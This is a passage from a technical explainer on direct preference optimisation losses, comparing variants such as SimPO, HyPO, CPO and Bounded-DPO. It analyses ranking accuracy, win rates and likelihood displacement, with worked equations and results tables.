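Correcting more rankings is useful mainly if it leads to better responses. The usual measure of response quality is the win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. Chen and colleagues find that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together early in training, when the policy is still close to the reference model. Once the policy has moved too far from the reference model, one tends to fall as the other rises.

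A likely reason is that ranking accuracy is measured on the fixed responses in a dataset, while win rate is measured on responses the policy writes itself. Early updates probably shift the policy towards general features of the chosen responses, which improves both. Later, the policy can separate individual training pairs by memorising them, which needn't improve the responses it writes. This fits Chen and colleagues' training runs, in which ranking accuracy rose substantially only after the model had begun to overfit.

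A good policy can have low ranking accuracy. Suppose a policy gives one poor answer a probability of 0.05 and spreads the remaining 0.95 evenly over 1,000 good answers. Each good answer has a probability of 0.00095, so the policy margin between any good answer and the poor one is about −4. Ranking accuracy on such pairs is zero, although 95% of the sampled answers are good. Correcting every ranking would raise the share of good answers by at most five percentage points.

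Results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that win rates can also improve without much change in rankings. Their Llama-3-8B model tuned with SimPO ranks about 55% of training pairs correctly, and the one tuned with DPO ranks about 56% of held-out pairs correctly. Yet their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are 30.7% for SimPO and 24.3% for DPO. This comparison is rough because the two accuracies were measured on different pairs.

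### Dropping the reference margin

If a developer wants the policy to rank every pair correctly, the simplest change is to remove the reference margin from the loss, as SimPO does. This changes the role of the coefficient β. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ξ-DPO* that a larger β in SimPO strengthens the gradient on wrongly ordered pairs and weakens it on pairs the policy already separates well.

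Suppose a model ranks one pair wrongly and another correctly, and the two responses in each pair differ by 0.5 in average log-probability per token. Without SimPO's target margin, the pairs' update weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at β = 2. At β = 10 they are 0.993 and 0.007, so nearly all of the learning comes from the wrongly ranked pair. Fan and colleagues have reservations about this, because they think badly misordered pairs are the most likely to disrupt training.

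Their own loss replaces SimPO's reward difference with a ratio. If $a_c$ and $a_r$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the two responses, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{a_c - a_r}{|a_c + a_r|}$$

The ratio ρ lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels out. The loss squares the amount by which ρ falls short of a target ξ, and it pulls back only weakly on pairs that exceed the target. For example, averages of −0.6 and −0.4 give ρ = −0.2. If ξ = 0.1, the loss pushes this pair's ratio six times as strongly as that of a correctly ranked pair with ρ = 0.05.

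Fan and colleagues suggest setting ξ at the 90th to 95th percentile of the initial ratios when the two responses are close in quality, and higher when they are far apart. This makes the target much easier to choose than SimPO's two coefficients. With this setting, at least nine in ten pairs start below the target, so the loss also trains the policy on many pairs that it already ranks correctly.

### Clipping the reference margin at zero

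Yuan and colleagues' Hybrid-DPO (HyPO) keeps the reference model only where it agrees with the label. It replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(m - \max(0, m_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big)$$

The clipped loss is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair with a reference margin of +8. For a pair with a margin of −30, it is the reference-free logistic loss, whose update weight stays above one half until the ranking is correct. Clipping therefore removes premature satisfaction, which occurs only on pairs with a negative reference margin.

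Clipping also changes which rankings are optimal. If raters disagree about a pair, some labels name the other response as chosen. For those labels the reference margin has the opposite sign, and HyPO leaves it unclipped. At a policy margin of zero, each label for the response that the reference model disfavours has a weight of ½, and each opposing label has a weight of $\sigma(\beta |m_{\text{ref}}|)$. The optimum therefore ranks this response first if

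$$\frac{\alpha}{2} > (1-\alpha)\, \sigma\big(\beta |m_{\text{ref}}|\big)$$

The table compares the share of raters that each loss requires before its optimum reverses the reference model's ranking.

| β times the size of the negative reference margin | Share needed under DPO | Share needed under HyPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 57% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 59% |
| 3 | 95% | 66% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 67% |

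Under HyPO, a two-thirds majority is always enough for the optimal policy to rank the majority's preferred response higher, however strongly the reference model disagrees. For the pair with 60% agreement and a reference margin of −10, HyPO's optimal policy margin is about +0.3, compared with −5.9 for DPO. HyPO therefore has a different optimum from DPO, one that gives much less weight to the reference model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this could amplify wrong labels.

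The best evidence for clipping comes from the earlier matched Llama-3-8B runs, in which DPO and HyPO differed only in the loss. Both used the SFT model as the reference and β = 0.01, and HyPO had no other additions. HyPO's responses beat DPO's 55.9% of the time in a direct comparison on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's final ranking accuracy is also 55.9%, by coincidence. Yuan and colleagues also trained a version of DPO with an added SFT loss on the chosen response.

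| Loss | Ranking accuracy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 55.9% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| DPO with SFT term | 56.3% | 26.1% | 21.9% |
| HyPO, clipping only | 60.4% | 28.8% | 28.5% |

Yuan and colleagues chose the weight of the SFT term that gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score. This gives the variant with that term an advantage, so HyPO's lead over it is fairly convincing.

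It is less clear that HyPO did better by preventing premature satisfaction. At β = 0.01, DPO's weights don't fall much. If the reference margins are about as spread out as those that Yang and colleagues measured on another Llama-3 model, a typical negative margin is around −37. HyPO's weight on that pair would then start at 0.59, compared with 0.50 for DPO, and would be 0.50 when the ranking flips, compared with 0.41 for DPO. Weighting wrongly ranked pairs about a fifth more seems a small change to produce the gains in the table. Runs with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

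The headline result is much larger, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across four models and three scores. But that version of HyPO has two further changes. Its reference is a model already tuned with SimPO, and the loss subtracts an extra margin of 10 from every pair:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(m - \max(0, m_{\text{ref}}) - 10\big)\Big)$$

Yuan and colleagues removed these additions in turn on two Llama-3 models and averaged the raw and length-controlled win rates. The full method scored 8.9 points above DPO. Without the extra margin it lost 1.5 points, without the better reference 4.1, and without both 4.2. Clipping alone therefore accounts for 4.7 of the 8.9 points, or about half. The ablation has no DPO run with the SimPO-tuned reference and the extra margin but without clipping, so it doesn't show whether clipping still helps once the other changes are in place.

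HyPO scored below DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for three of the four models, although Yuan and colleagues say that it maintains or improves performance on all their general benchmarks relative to the baselines. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 74.8% before preference training, 73.5% with DPO and 70.3% with HyPO. Averaged over all six benchmarks, HyPO was ahead of DPO for three models and slightly behind for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

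### Adding a margin or a constraint

Yang and colleagues change the RLHF objective before deriving a loss from it. Their Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO) adds the average policy margin, multiplied by a coefficient γ, as a further reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for a single pair,

$$\Delta r = \beta(m^* - m_{\text{ref}}) - \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

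They substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model, as DPO does. The last term contains the unknown optimal policy, so they evaluate it with the reference model instead, which makes it a fixed number for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta d - \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

where $d$ is the relative margin. Subtracting a positive number keeps the update weight higher for longer and raises the policy margin at the optimum. If γ is large enough, that margin is positive for every pair in the dataset.

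The derivation has a serious problem, because the new objective has no maximum. As the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, its negative logarithm grows without limit, while the reward and the KL penalty stay finite. The best policy would therefore give every rejected response a probability of zero. The equation above describes at most a local optimum, although Yang and colleagues assume the objective is strictly concave and has a unique solution.

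The added term is also too large. A response with a log-probability of −60 has an inverse probability of about $10^{26}$. With Yang and colleagues' value of γ = 0.25, the update weight would be indistinguishable from 1 for any margin that could arise in training. CPO would then be unweighted DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate. For a response with that log-probability and β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues' bound on the error of using the reference model in the last term requires γ to be below about $2 \times 10^{-28}$.

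The experiments presumably use probabilities on some other scale, because the length-controlled win rate was 26.3% at γ = 0.15 and 34.0% at γ = 0.25. If all weights were already 1, changing γ couldn't have had this effect. If the formula used average probabilities per token, with an average log-probability of −0.5, the added term would be about 0.82 and the initial update weight 0.70. CPO would then be close to DPO with a constant extra margin.

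With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO beat DPO by 26.6% to 25.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and by 32.6% to 28.9% on Arena-Hard. The gap was larger when Yang and colleagues started from the reference models they had made worse by training on rejected responses. Under a newer judge, DPO then scored between 15.5% and 17.2%, and CPO between 24.3% and 27.6%. These results suggest that a stronger push helps when the reference model is bad. But Yang and colleagues don't give DPO's score for the original model under the newer judge, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the bad reference.

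Yang and colleagues' second loss, E-CPOC, replaces the added reward with a hard constraint. The policy has to maximise the RLHF objective while keeping the policy margin of every pair at or above a positive threshold γ. If the ordinary optimum already satisfies the constraint, nothing changes. Otherwise the policy margin should equal γ, so the constrained optimum is

$$m^* = \max\left(\gamma,\; m_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}\right)$$

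Without a reward model, nobody knows Δr. Yang and colleagues therefore compute the required correction as if Δr were zero, which is the worst case. For a hard maximum, the resulting loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{E-CPOC}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(m - \max(\gamma, m_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big)$$

This is HyPO with a threshold of γ instead of zero, and HyPO also allows nonzero thresholds. Both papers propose a smooth version of the maximum, and these versions are algebraically identical too.

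E-CPOC thus gives a rationale for clipping as an approximation to RLHF with the constraint that the policy must rank every labelled pair correctly. But its worst-case assumption makes it overshoot the optimum of that constrained problem. With β = 0.1, a reference margin of −10, 60% agreement among raters and γ = 1, the constrained optimum is a policy margin of 1. E-CPOC's target is 1 plus the full reward correction of 4.1, or 5.1. Yang and colleagues call E-CPOC and the constrained problem equivalent in the sense that E-CPOC's margin is at least as large as the constrained optimum.

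They didn't test E-CPOC, but they did test DPO with the reference margin clipped at zero, the basic form of HyPO. It scored 23.9% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, far below CPO's 34.0% with the same judge. This low score is hard to reconcile with the large benefit of clipping in Yuan and colleagues' matched runs. However, the two groups used different starting models and judges, and clipping changes the size of the updates, so it may need its own learning rate and β. Comparing clipped DPO with ordinary DPO under the newer judge would have been more informative here than comparing it with CPO.

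### Penalising the reference model's own answer

A third approach leaves the reference margin in the loss and adds a penalty that is active only while the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, applies this penalty to a response outside the pair. Before training, the reference model generates an answer $y_g$ to each prompt by choosing the most probable token at every step. During training, the loss for a pair is

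$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{sg}\big[\max(0, -m)\big]\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}(y_g)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operator and λ is a coefficient. The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}$ falls as the policy gives $y_g$ a lower average log-probability per token. If the policy margin is positive, the multiplier is zero and only the DPO loss remains. If it is negative, the multiplier grows in proportion to the size of the error.

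The penalty lowers the probability of $y_g$ and acts only indirectly on the two responses in the pair, through shared parameters. It can help to correct the ranking only if it lowers the probability of the rejected response more than that of the chosen one. That is plausible when the rejected response resembles what the reference model would write, but sometimes the chosen response will resemble that more closely.

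The multiplier uses total log-probabilities, so it also responds to length. Suppose the policy margin is −50 because the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, and $y_g$ has 500 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5. At Sun's best settings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the penalty pushes down the log-probability of $y_g$ with a strength of 0.12, while the DPO loss at β = 0.1 initially pushes on each response in the pair with a strength of 0.05. The loss would then push hardest against the reference model's own answer, which may be good. Sun leaves distinguishing harmful from acceptable reference answers to future work.

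The method nevertheless had the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for both models in the experiments.

| Loss | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-IT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 41.8% | 66.9% |
| SimPO | 44.0% | 73.1% |
| AlphaDPO, which adapts SimPO's target margin to each pair | 41.5% | 74.9% |
| DPO with the penalty | 46.4% | 78.2% |

Sun chose the settings by their scores on the same benchmark, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. The form of the penalty matters a lot. On the Llama model, penalising the individual tokens of $y_g$ gave 41.4%, slightly worse than plain DPO. Making the penalty proportional to the ranking error matters less, since a constant penalty on all wrongly ranked pairs reached 45.2%.

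Sun doesn't report how many rankings the method corrects. Every variant switches the penalty off when the policy ranks a pair correctly. Without a run that penalises the reference answer on every pair, it is unclear whether the gain comes from focusing on wrongly ranked pairs or from moving the policy away from the reference model's usual answers.

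## Where probability moves when DPO corrects a ranking

A larger policy margin can come from a change in either response. In pair A from the earlier table of invented log-probabilities, the chosen response's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected one's fell by 2. If they had instead fallen by 5 and 9, the policy margin and the DPO loss would have been the same, but the chosen response would have become about 150 times less likely than before.

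Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during preference training even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

### One DPO step on three responses

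The three-response example starts with probabilities of 0.1 for the chosen response, 0.4 for the rejected one and 0.5 for all others combined. A DPO step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, which is 0.1 here, including the update weight. The changes in log-probability are calculated as they were for SFT, with a probability-weighted average score change of −0.03. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the chosen and rejected responses' starting probabilities swapped, so that the policy ranks the pair correctly.

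| Response | Probability, wrongly ranked | Change in log-probability | Probability, correctly ranked | Change in log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen | 0.1 | +0.13 | 0.4 | +0.07 |
| Rejected | 0.4 | −0.07 | 0.1 | −0.13 |
| All others | 0.5 | +0.03 | 0.5 | −0.03 |

The margin grows by 0.20 in both cases, mostly because the chosen response becomes more likely when the ranking is wrong, and mostly because the rejected response becomes less likely when the ranking is right. On the wrongly ranked pair, the rejected response loses 0.028 of probability. The chosen response gains 0.013 of that, and responses outside the pair gain the other 0.015, which is more than half.

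For a step of size $s$ and probabilities $p_c$ and $p_r$, the three changes are

$$\Delta \log p_c = s(1 - p_c + p_r), \qquad \Delta \log p_r = -s(1 + p_c - p_r), \qquad \Delta \log p_{\text{other}} = s(p_r - p_c)$$

If each response has its own independent score, a DPO step on a pair always raises the chosen response's probability, however the policy ranks the pair. Likelihood displacement, in which that probability falls during training, must therefore come from parameters that the responses share.

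The difference between the two cases is noticeable only if $p_r - p_c$ is fairly large. Whole responses with log-probabilities around −60 have negligible probabilities, so the chosen response's log-probability would rise and the rejected one's would fall by almost exactly 0.1. The example better describes the position where two responses first differ, because the two tokens there share one softmax and probabilities like 0.1 and 0.4 are common.

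### A gradient field over two probabilities

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, analyse the same question by treating the two responses' probabilities as the variables and computing the direction in which the loss falls fastest. If $w$ is the update weight, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi(y_c)} = -\frac{\beta w}{\pi(y_c)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi(y_r)} = \frac{\beta w}{\pi(y_r)}$$

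So the pull on the chosen probability is $\pi(y_r)/\pi(y_c)$ times as strong as the pull on the rejected one. This ratio is 4 for the wrongly ranked pair above and 1/4 after the swap.

Feng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DPO generally lowers the rejected response faster than it raises the chosen one. Their variables are the probabilities divided by their reference values, which makes the ratio $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the relative margin. They argue that this ratio is always below 1 because training moves the chosen response's probability above its reference value and the rejected one's below, but it is exactly 1 when training starts. When they plot the field, they set both reference probabilities to 1, so the ratio becomes $e^{-m}$, which is above 1 whenever the policy margin $m$ is negative. They note themselves that the field mainly raises the chosen response in the corner where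 that response is unlikely and the rejected one is likely. Their general conclusion therefore fails for wrongly ranked pairs.

The field is also a limited guide to training, because gradient descent changes parameters and can't set probabilities directly. In the three-response example, the step raises the chosen response's probability by 0.013 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.028, a ratio of about 0.5, compared with 4 in the field. The field leaves out the effect of the softmax, which makes small probabilities move by small amounts. It also has no third response to receive probability. The derivative for the chosen response is always negative, so following the field always raises that response's probability and can't produce likelihood displacement. Feng and colleagues left experiments to future work.

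In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) use the same variables and warn that the factor $1/\pi(y_r)$ causes unbounded updates as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. This factor cancels when the gradient is taken with respect to the scores, and the push on a token of probability $p$ is then proportional to $1-p$, as in SFT. A milder asymmetry remains, because $1-p$ rises towards 1 as rejected tokens become unlikely and falls towards 0 as chosen tokens become likely.

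### How the chosen response can fall

Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the change in each response's probability after one small DPO step. In log-probabilities, their result is

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c) \approx \eta\beta w \left(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_r) \approx \eta\beta w \left(g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\right)$$

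where η is the learning rate. The squared length $\|g_c\|^2$ is the effect on the chosen response of pushing it up. The inner product $g_c \cdot g_r$ is the effect on it of pushing down the rejected response. For the wrongly ranked pair in the three-response example, these are 1.22 and −0.08, and the difference of 1.30 gives the +0.13 in the table.

The chosen response falls if the inner product exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. Similar responses have a large inner product, but similarity isn't enough. The condition is equivalent to

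$$\cos(g_c, g_r) > \frac{\|g_c\|}{\|g_r\|}$$

so the rejected response's gradient also has to be longer than the chosen one's. Suppose the lengths are 1 and 2 and the cosine is 0.8. The chosen response then changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the rejected one by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4, in units of $\eta\beta w$. The policy margin grows by 1.8 even though both responses fall.

To first order, a step on a pair never shrinks that pair's margin, because the change in the margin is proportional to $\|g_c - g_r\|^2$. Jian and colleagues also claim this for the plain difference in probability, but that doesn't follow when the inner product of $g_c$ and $g_r$ is positive. If the chosen response starts out much more probable than the rejected one, the same fall in log-probability lowers its probability by more.

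When Jian and colleagues tracked a DPO run with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the probability of the chosen response rose slowly and then fell, while that of the rejected response fell throughout. The term $\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r$ went from positive to negative, as the formula requires. A likely reason is that the rejected response's gradient grows as its tokens become less probable, which would make displacement more of a problem late in training.

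### Preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Displacement can occur with a single prompt and one-token responses. Razin and colleagues used a dataset of statements that the model must agree or disagree with, and fine-tuned three models for one epoch on the chosen token. They then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

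| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Among the tokens that gained most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes (lower case) |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The third row is harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer. In the other rows, some of it moved to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

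This happens because of how a language model computes scores. The network condenses the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and each token $v$ has its own vector $W_v$. The token's score is the inner product $W_v \cdot h$. To raise the chosen token's score relative to the rejected token's, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_c - W_r$, which also raises the score of every other token whose vector has a positive inner product with that direction.

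Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, with No at (1, 0), Never at (1.5, −0.5) and Yes at (−1, 0). The direction $W_c - W_r$ is then (−0.5, 0.5). A step equal to this vector changes the score of No by −0.5, of Never by −1 and of Yes by +0.5. No, the preferred response, has gained on Never, but Yes has gained on both. Subtracting Never from No removes most of what the two words have in common, which here is their negative meaning.

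DPO also updates the token vectors, which raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one by equal amounts, as in the example with independent scores. The chosen token loses probability only if the effect of the change in $h$ outweighs the effect of this update.

### CHES and the refusal experiment

For responses of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a similar condition that also involves the hidden embeddings at every position. They simplify it to the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and the rejected response, then

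$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition on gradients, but uses hidden embeddings instead. It takes much less compute because it needs one forward pass over the dataset and no training. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

To test whether the CHES score predicts displacement, models were trained separately on five subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each selected at a different score level. For every model, the order of the subsets by score matched their order by change in the log-probability of chosen responses. That log-probability fell sharply in the subsets with the highest scores and rose in those with the lowest. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the two responses and the inner product of their last hidden embeddings, didn't predict displacement.

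The CHES score depends strongly on the lengths of the two responses. If every position had the same hidden embedding of norm 1, the score would be $|y_c|\,(|y_r| - |y_c|)$. A 100-token chosen response and a 200-token rejected one would then score +10,000, and swapping the lengths would give −20,000. Real embeddings vary, but for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between them are positive. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues find that the rejected response is often the longer one in pairs with high scores.

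Their most worrying result concerns safety training. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two responses from Gemma-2B-IT and two from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above other responses and used a reward model to break ties. DPO training on these pairs should have made the models refuse more often, but it lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

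Both models already refused most of the prompts, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO then has to make one refusal less likely in favour of a very similar one, as with No and Never. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered refusal rates, as did training only on pairs of compliant answers. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices didn't cause the drop.

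When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, the drop disappeared and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% also worked. The kept pairs mostly contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by discarding pairs where both responses refuse or both comply. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign for general instruction following, because DPO works well there.

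### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland describe a mechanism that comes only from pushing down the rejected response. In a softmax, a gradient step of size $s$ that reduces the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ lowers that token's score by $s(1-p)$ and raises the score of every other token by $s$ times its probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gains the most. The table shows a step of size 0.1 on four tokens, pushing down either the least likely or the most likely one.

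| Token | Probability | Change in log-probability, pushing down D | Change in log-probability, pushing down A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | +0.015 | −0.006 |
| B | 0.10 | −0.055 | +0.024 |
| C | 0.09 | −0.056 | +0.023 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.164 | +0.015 |

Pushing down D raises A's probability by 0.012, although D loses less than 0.002. The rest comes from B and C, which may be good continuations. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in a softmax classifier, the most likely option other than the one pushed down always gains probability. The other options tend to lose more when the distribution is more concentrated and when the rejected option is less likely. When A is pushed down instead, all the alternatives gain.

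If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, DPO's push on the chosen token cancels the squeezing, as Ren and Sutherland acknowledge. Together, the two pushes change the chosen token's score by $+s$ and the rejected token's by $-s$, which is the step in the three-response example. Squeezing can occur only after the two responses have diverged. It then acts on the rejected response's positions and affects the chosen response through shared parameters.

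Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen responses, the rejected responses and rephrased versions of both all eventually fell. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response, given the text before it. Over eight epochs, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. Running SFT for longer before DPO, which concentrates the distribution, made the log-probabilities of the other responses fall faster.

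Close rephrasings of the chosen response did not gain probability, which is evidence that probability was not moving only to equally good wordings. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

Probability can shift to the model's most probable response even when the chosen responses also gain probability. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained it to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones. They left the model's most probable answer out of the training data. The five correct answers gained probability and the five incorrect ones lost it, but the omitted answer also gained probability.

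### Do wrongly ranked pairs suffer less?

Squeezing should be weaker on wrongly ranked pairs, at least at first, because their rejected responses are relatively likely. The gradient condition also supports this. If the two responses have equal lengths, the rejected one is more probable and usually has smaller pushes on its scores, so $g_r$ is probably shorter than $g_c$, in which case the chosen response's probability can't fall. When the ranking is wrong because the chosen response is longer, the CHES score tends to be low.

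The largest displacement in Razin and colleagues' single-token experiments occurred in pairs that the models already ranked correctly. After SFT, the chosen tokens in the table had average probabilities between 0.65 and 0.99, which left little probability for the rejected tokens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses on which the loss is already small.

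Ren and Sutherland tested the idea more directly by running SFT on both responses in each pair before DPO, which considerably raised the rejected response's probability. The probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly during DPO. Before DPO, the model trained this way won only 47% of comparisons with the model trained the usual way. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

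Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, later tested the same preparation on Pythia-410M with HH-RLHF, and the results were less encouraging. During DPO, the log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 20.3 with the preparation and 27.6 without the preparation, but that of chosen responses fell by 12.2 with it and 11.9 without it. Making the rejected response more likely seems to protect the rest of the distribution better than it protects the chosen response.

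A negative policy margin is weak evidence that the rejected response is likely in absolute terms. When another model wrote both responses, both can contain tokens to which the policy assigns very low probability, and squeezing depends on those tokens. Displacement is probably smaller for wrongly ranked pairs early in training, but this advantage shrinks as DPO corrects the ranking, because the correction usually involves pushing the rejected response down. Comparing pairs of similar length with positive and negative reference margins in the same run would show how large the advantage is.

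### Repairs

Most repairs strengthen the push on the chosen response relative to the push on the rejected one. If a loss pushes them with strengths $a$ and $b$, the chosen response rises as long as

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{g_c \cdot g_r}{\|g_c\|^2}$$

For DPO, $a/b$ is 1. In the earlier example with gradients of lengths 1 and 2, the right-hand side is 1.6, so a ratio of 2 would be enough to stop the fall.

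The simplest repair adds the SFT loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a coefficient α. This makes the ratio $1 + \alpha/(\beta w)$. At β = 0.1 and α = 1, the ratio starts at 21, which rules out almost any displacement but makes the update to the chosen response mostly SFT. At α = 0.01, it starts at 1.2. As the update weight $w$ falls, the SFT term makes up more of the update. When Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with α = 1 for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, this pushed the probability of the chosen responses toward 1 and moved the policy far from the reference model. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES score raised refusal rates more.

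DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response has fallen below its reference probability:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta d - \lambda \max\left(0,\; -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

The ratio is $1 + \lambda$ while the penalty is active and 1 otherwise. Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive keeps the probability of chosen responses from falling but doesn't do much to raise it. In a toy problem with four prompts, it left one chosen response almost exactly at its reference probability. But in their Qwen run, it raised the probability of the chosen responses and kept the model close to the reference model.

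Their own loss, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability under the policy with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r) = \lambda\, \pi(y_r) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)$$

The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)$, so pushing the rejected response towards zero soon stops reducing the loss. This also puts a floor under the chosen response. If training starts from the reference model and the pair's loss never rises, then $\pi(y_c)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r)$ stays at or above its starting value of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)$, and hence

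$$\pi(y_c) \ge (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)$$

At the recommended λ = 0.5, the chosen response can lose at most half of its probability. In Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run, by comparison, the log-probability fell by 11.9, which means the probability shrank by a factor of about 150,000. This limit of one half is guaranteed only for a pair trained on its own, because in a dataset the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

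At λ = 0.5, the ratio $a/b$ starts at 2 and reaches about 21 once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 3. Bounded-DPO therefore almost stops pushing the rejected response down after a drop of a few units, however likely that response still is. Most of the change needed to correct a reference margin of −10 would then have to come from raising the chosen response.

Cho and colleagues compared the losses on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and on GSM8K.

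| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO scores highest in every column, but each number comes from a single training run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 73% has a sampling error of about 2 points, which is as large as the differences between the scores. Fixing displacement doesn't seem to change these benchmark scores much.

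Mouiche and Bahi's gradient gating reduces the push on a rejected response only once that response has become unlikely. Their loss, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities and the threshold τ is 0.1. The loss treats the gate as a constant when computing gradients, so $a/b$ is $1/g$. A rejected response with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token has $s = 0.61$ and a gate of almost exactly 1, which leaves DPO unchanged. At $s = 0.05$ the gate is 0.08. A second version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, with τ = 0.005, and never reduces the push by more than 56%. Gating seems better suited to wrongly ranked pairs than Bounded-DPO, because it keeps pushing at full strength while the rejected response is still likely.

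The table shows changes in log-probability on HH-RLHF with Pythia-410M. DPO-Shift scales the rejected term by the same factor for all pairs, and Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets.

| Loss | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
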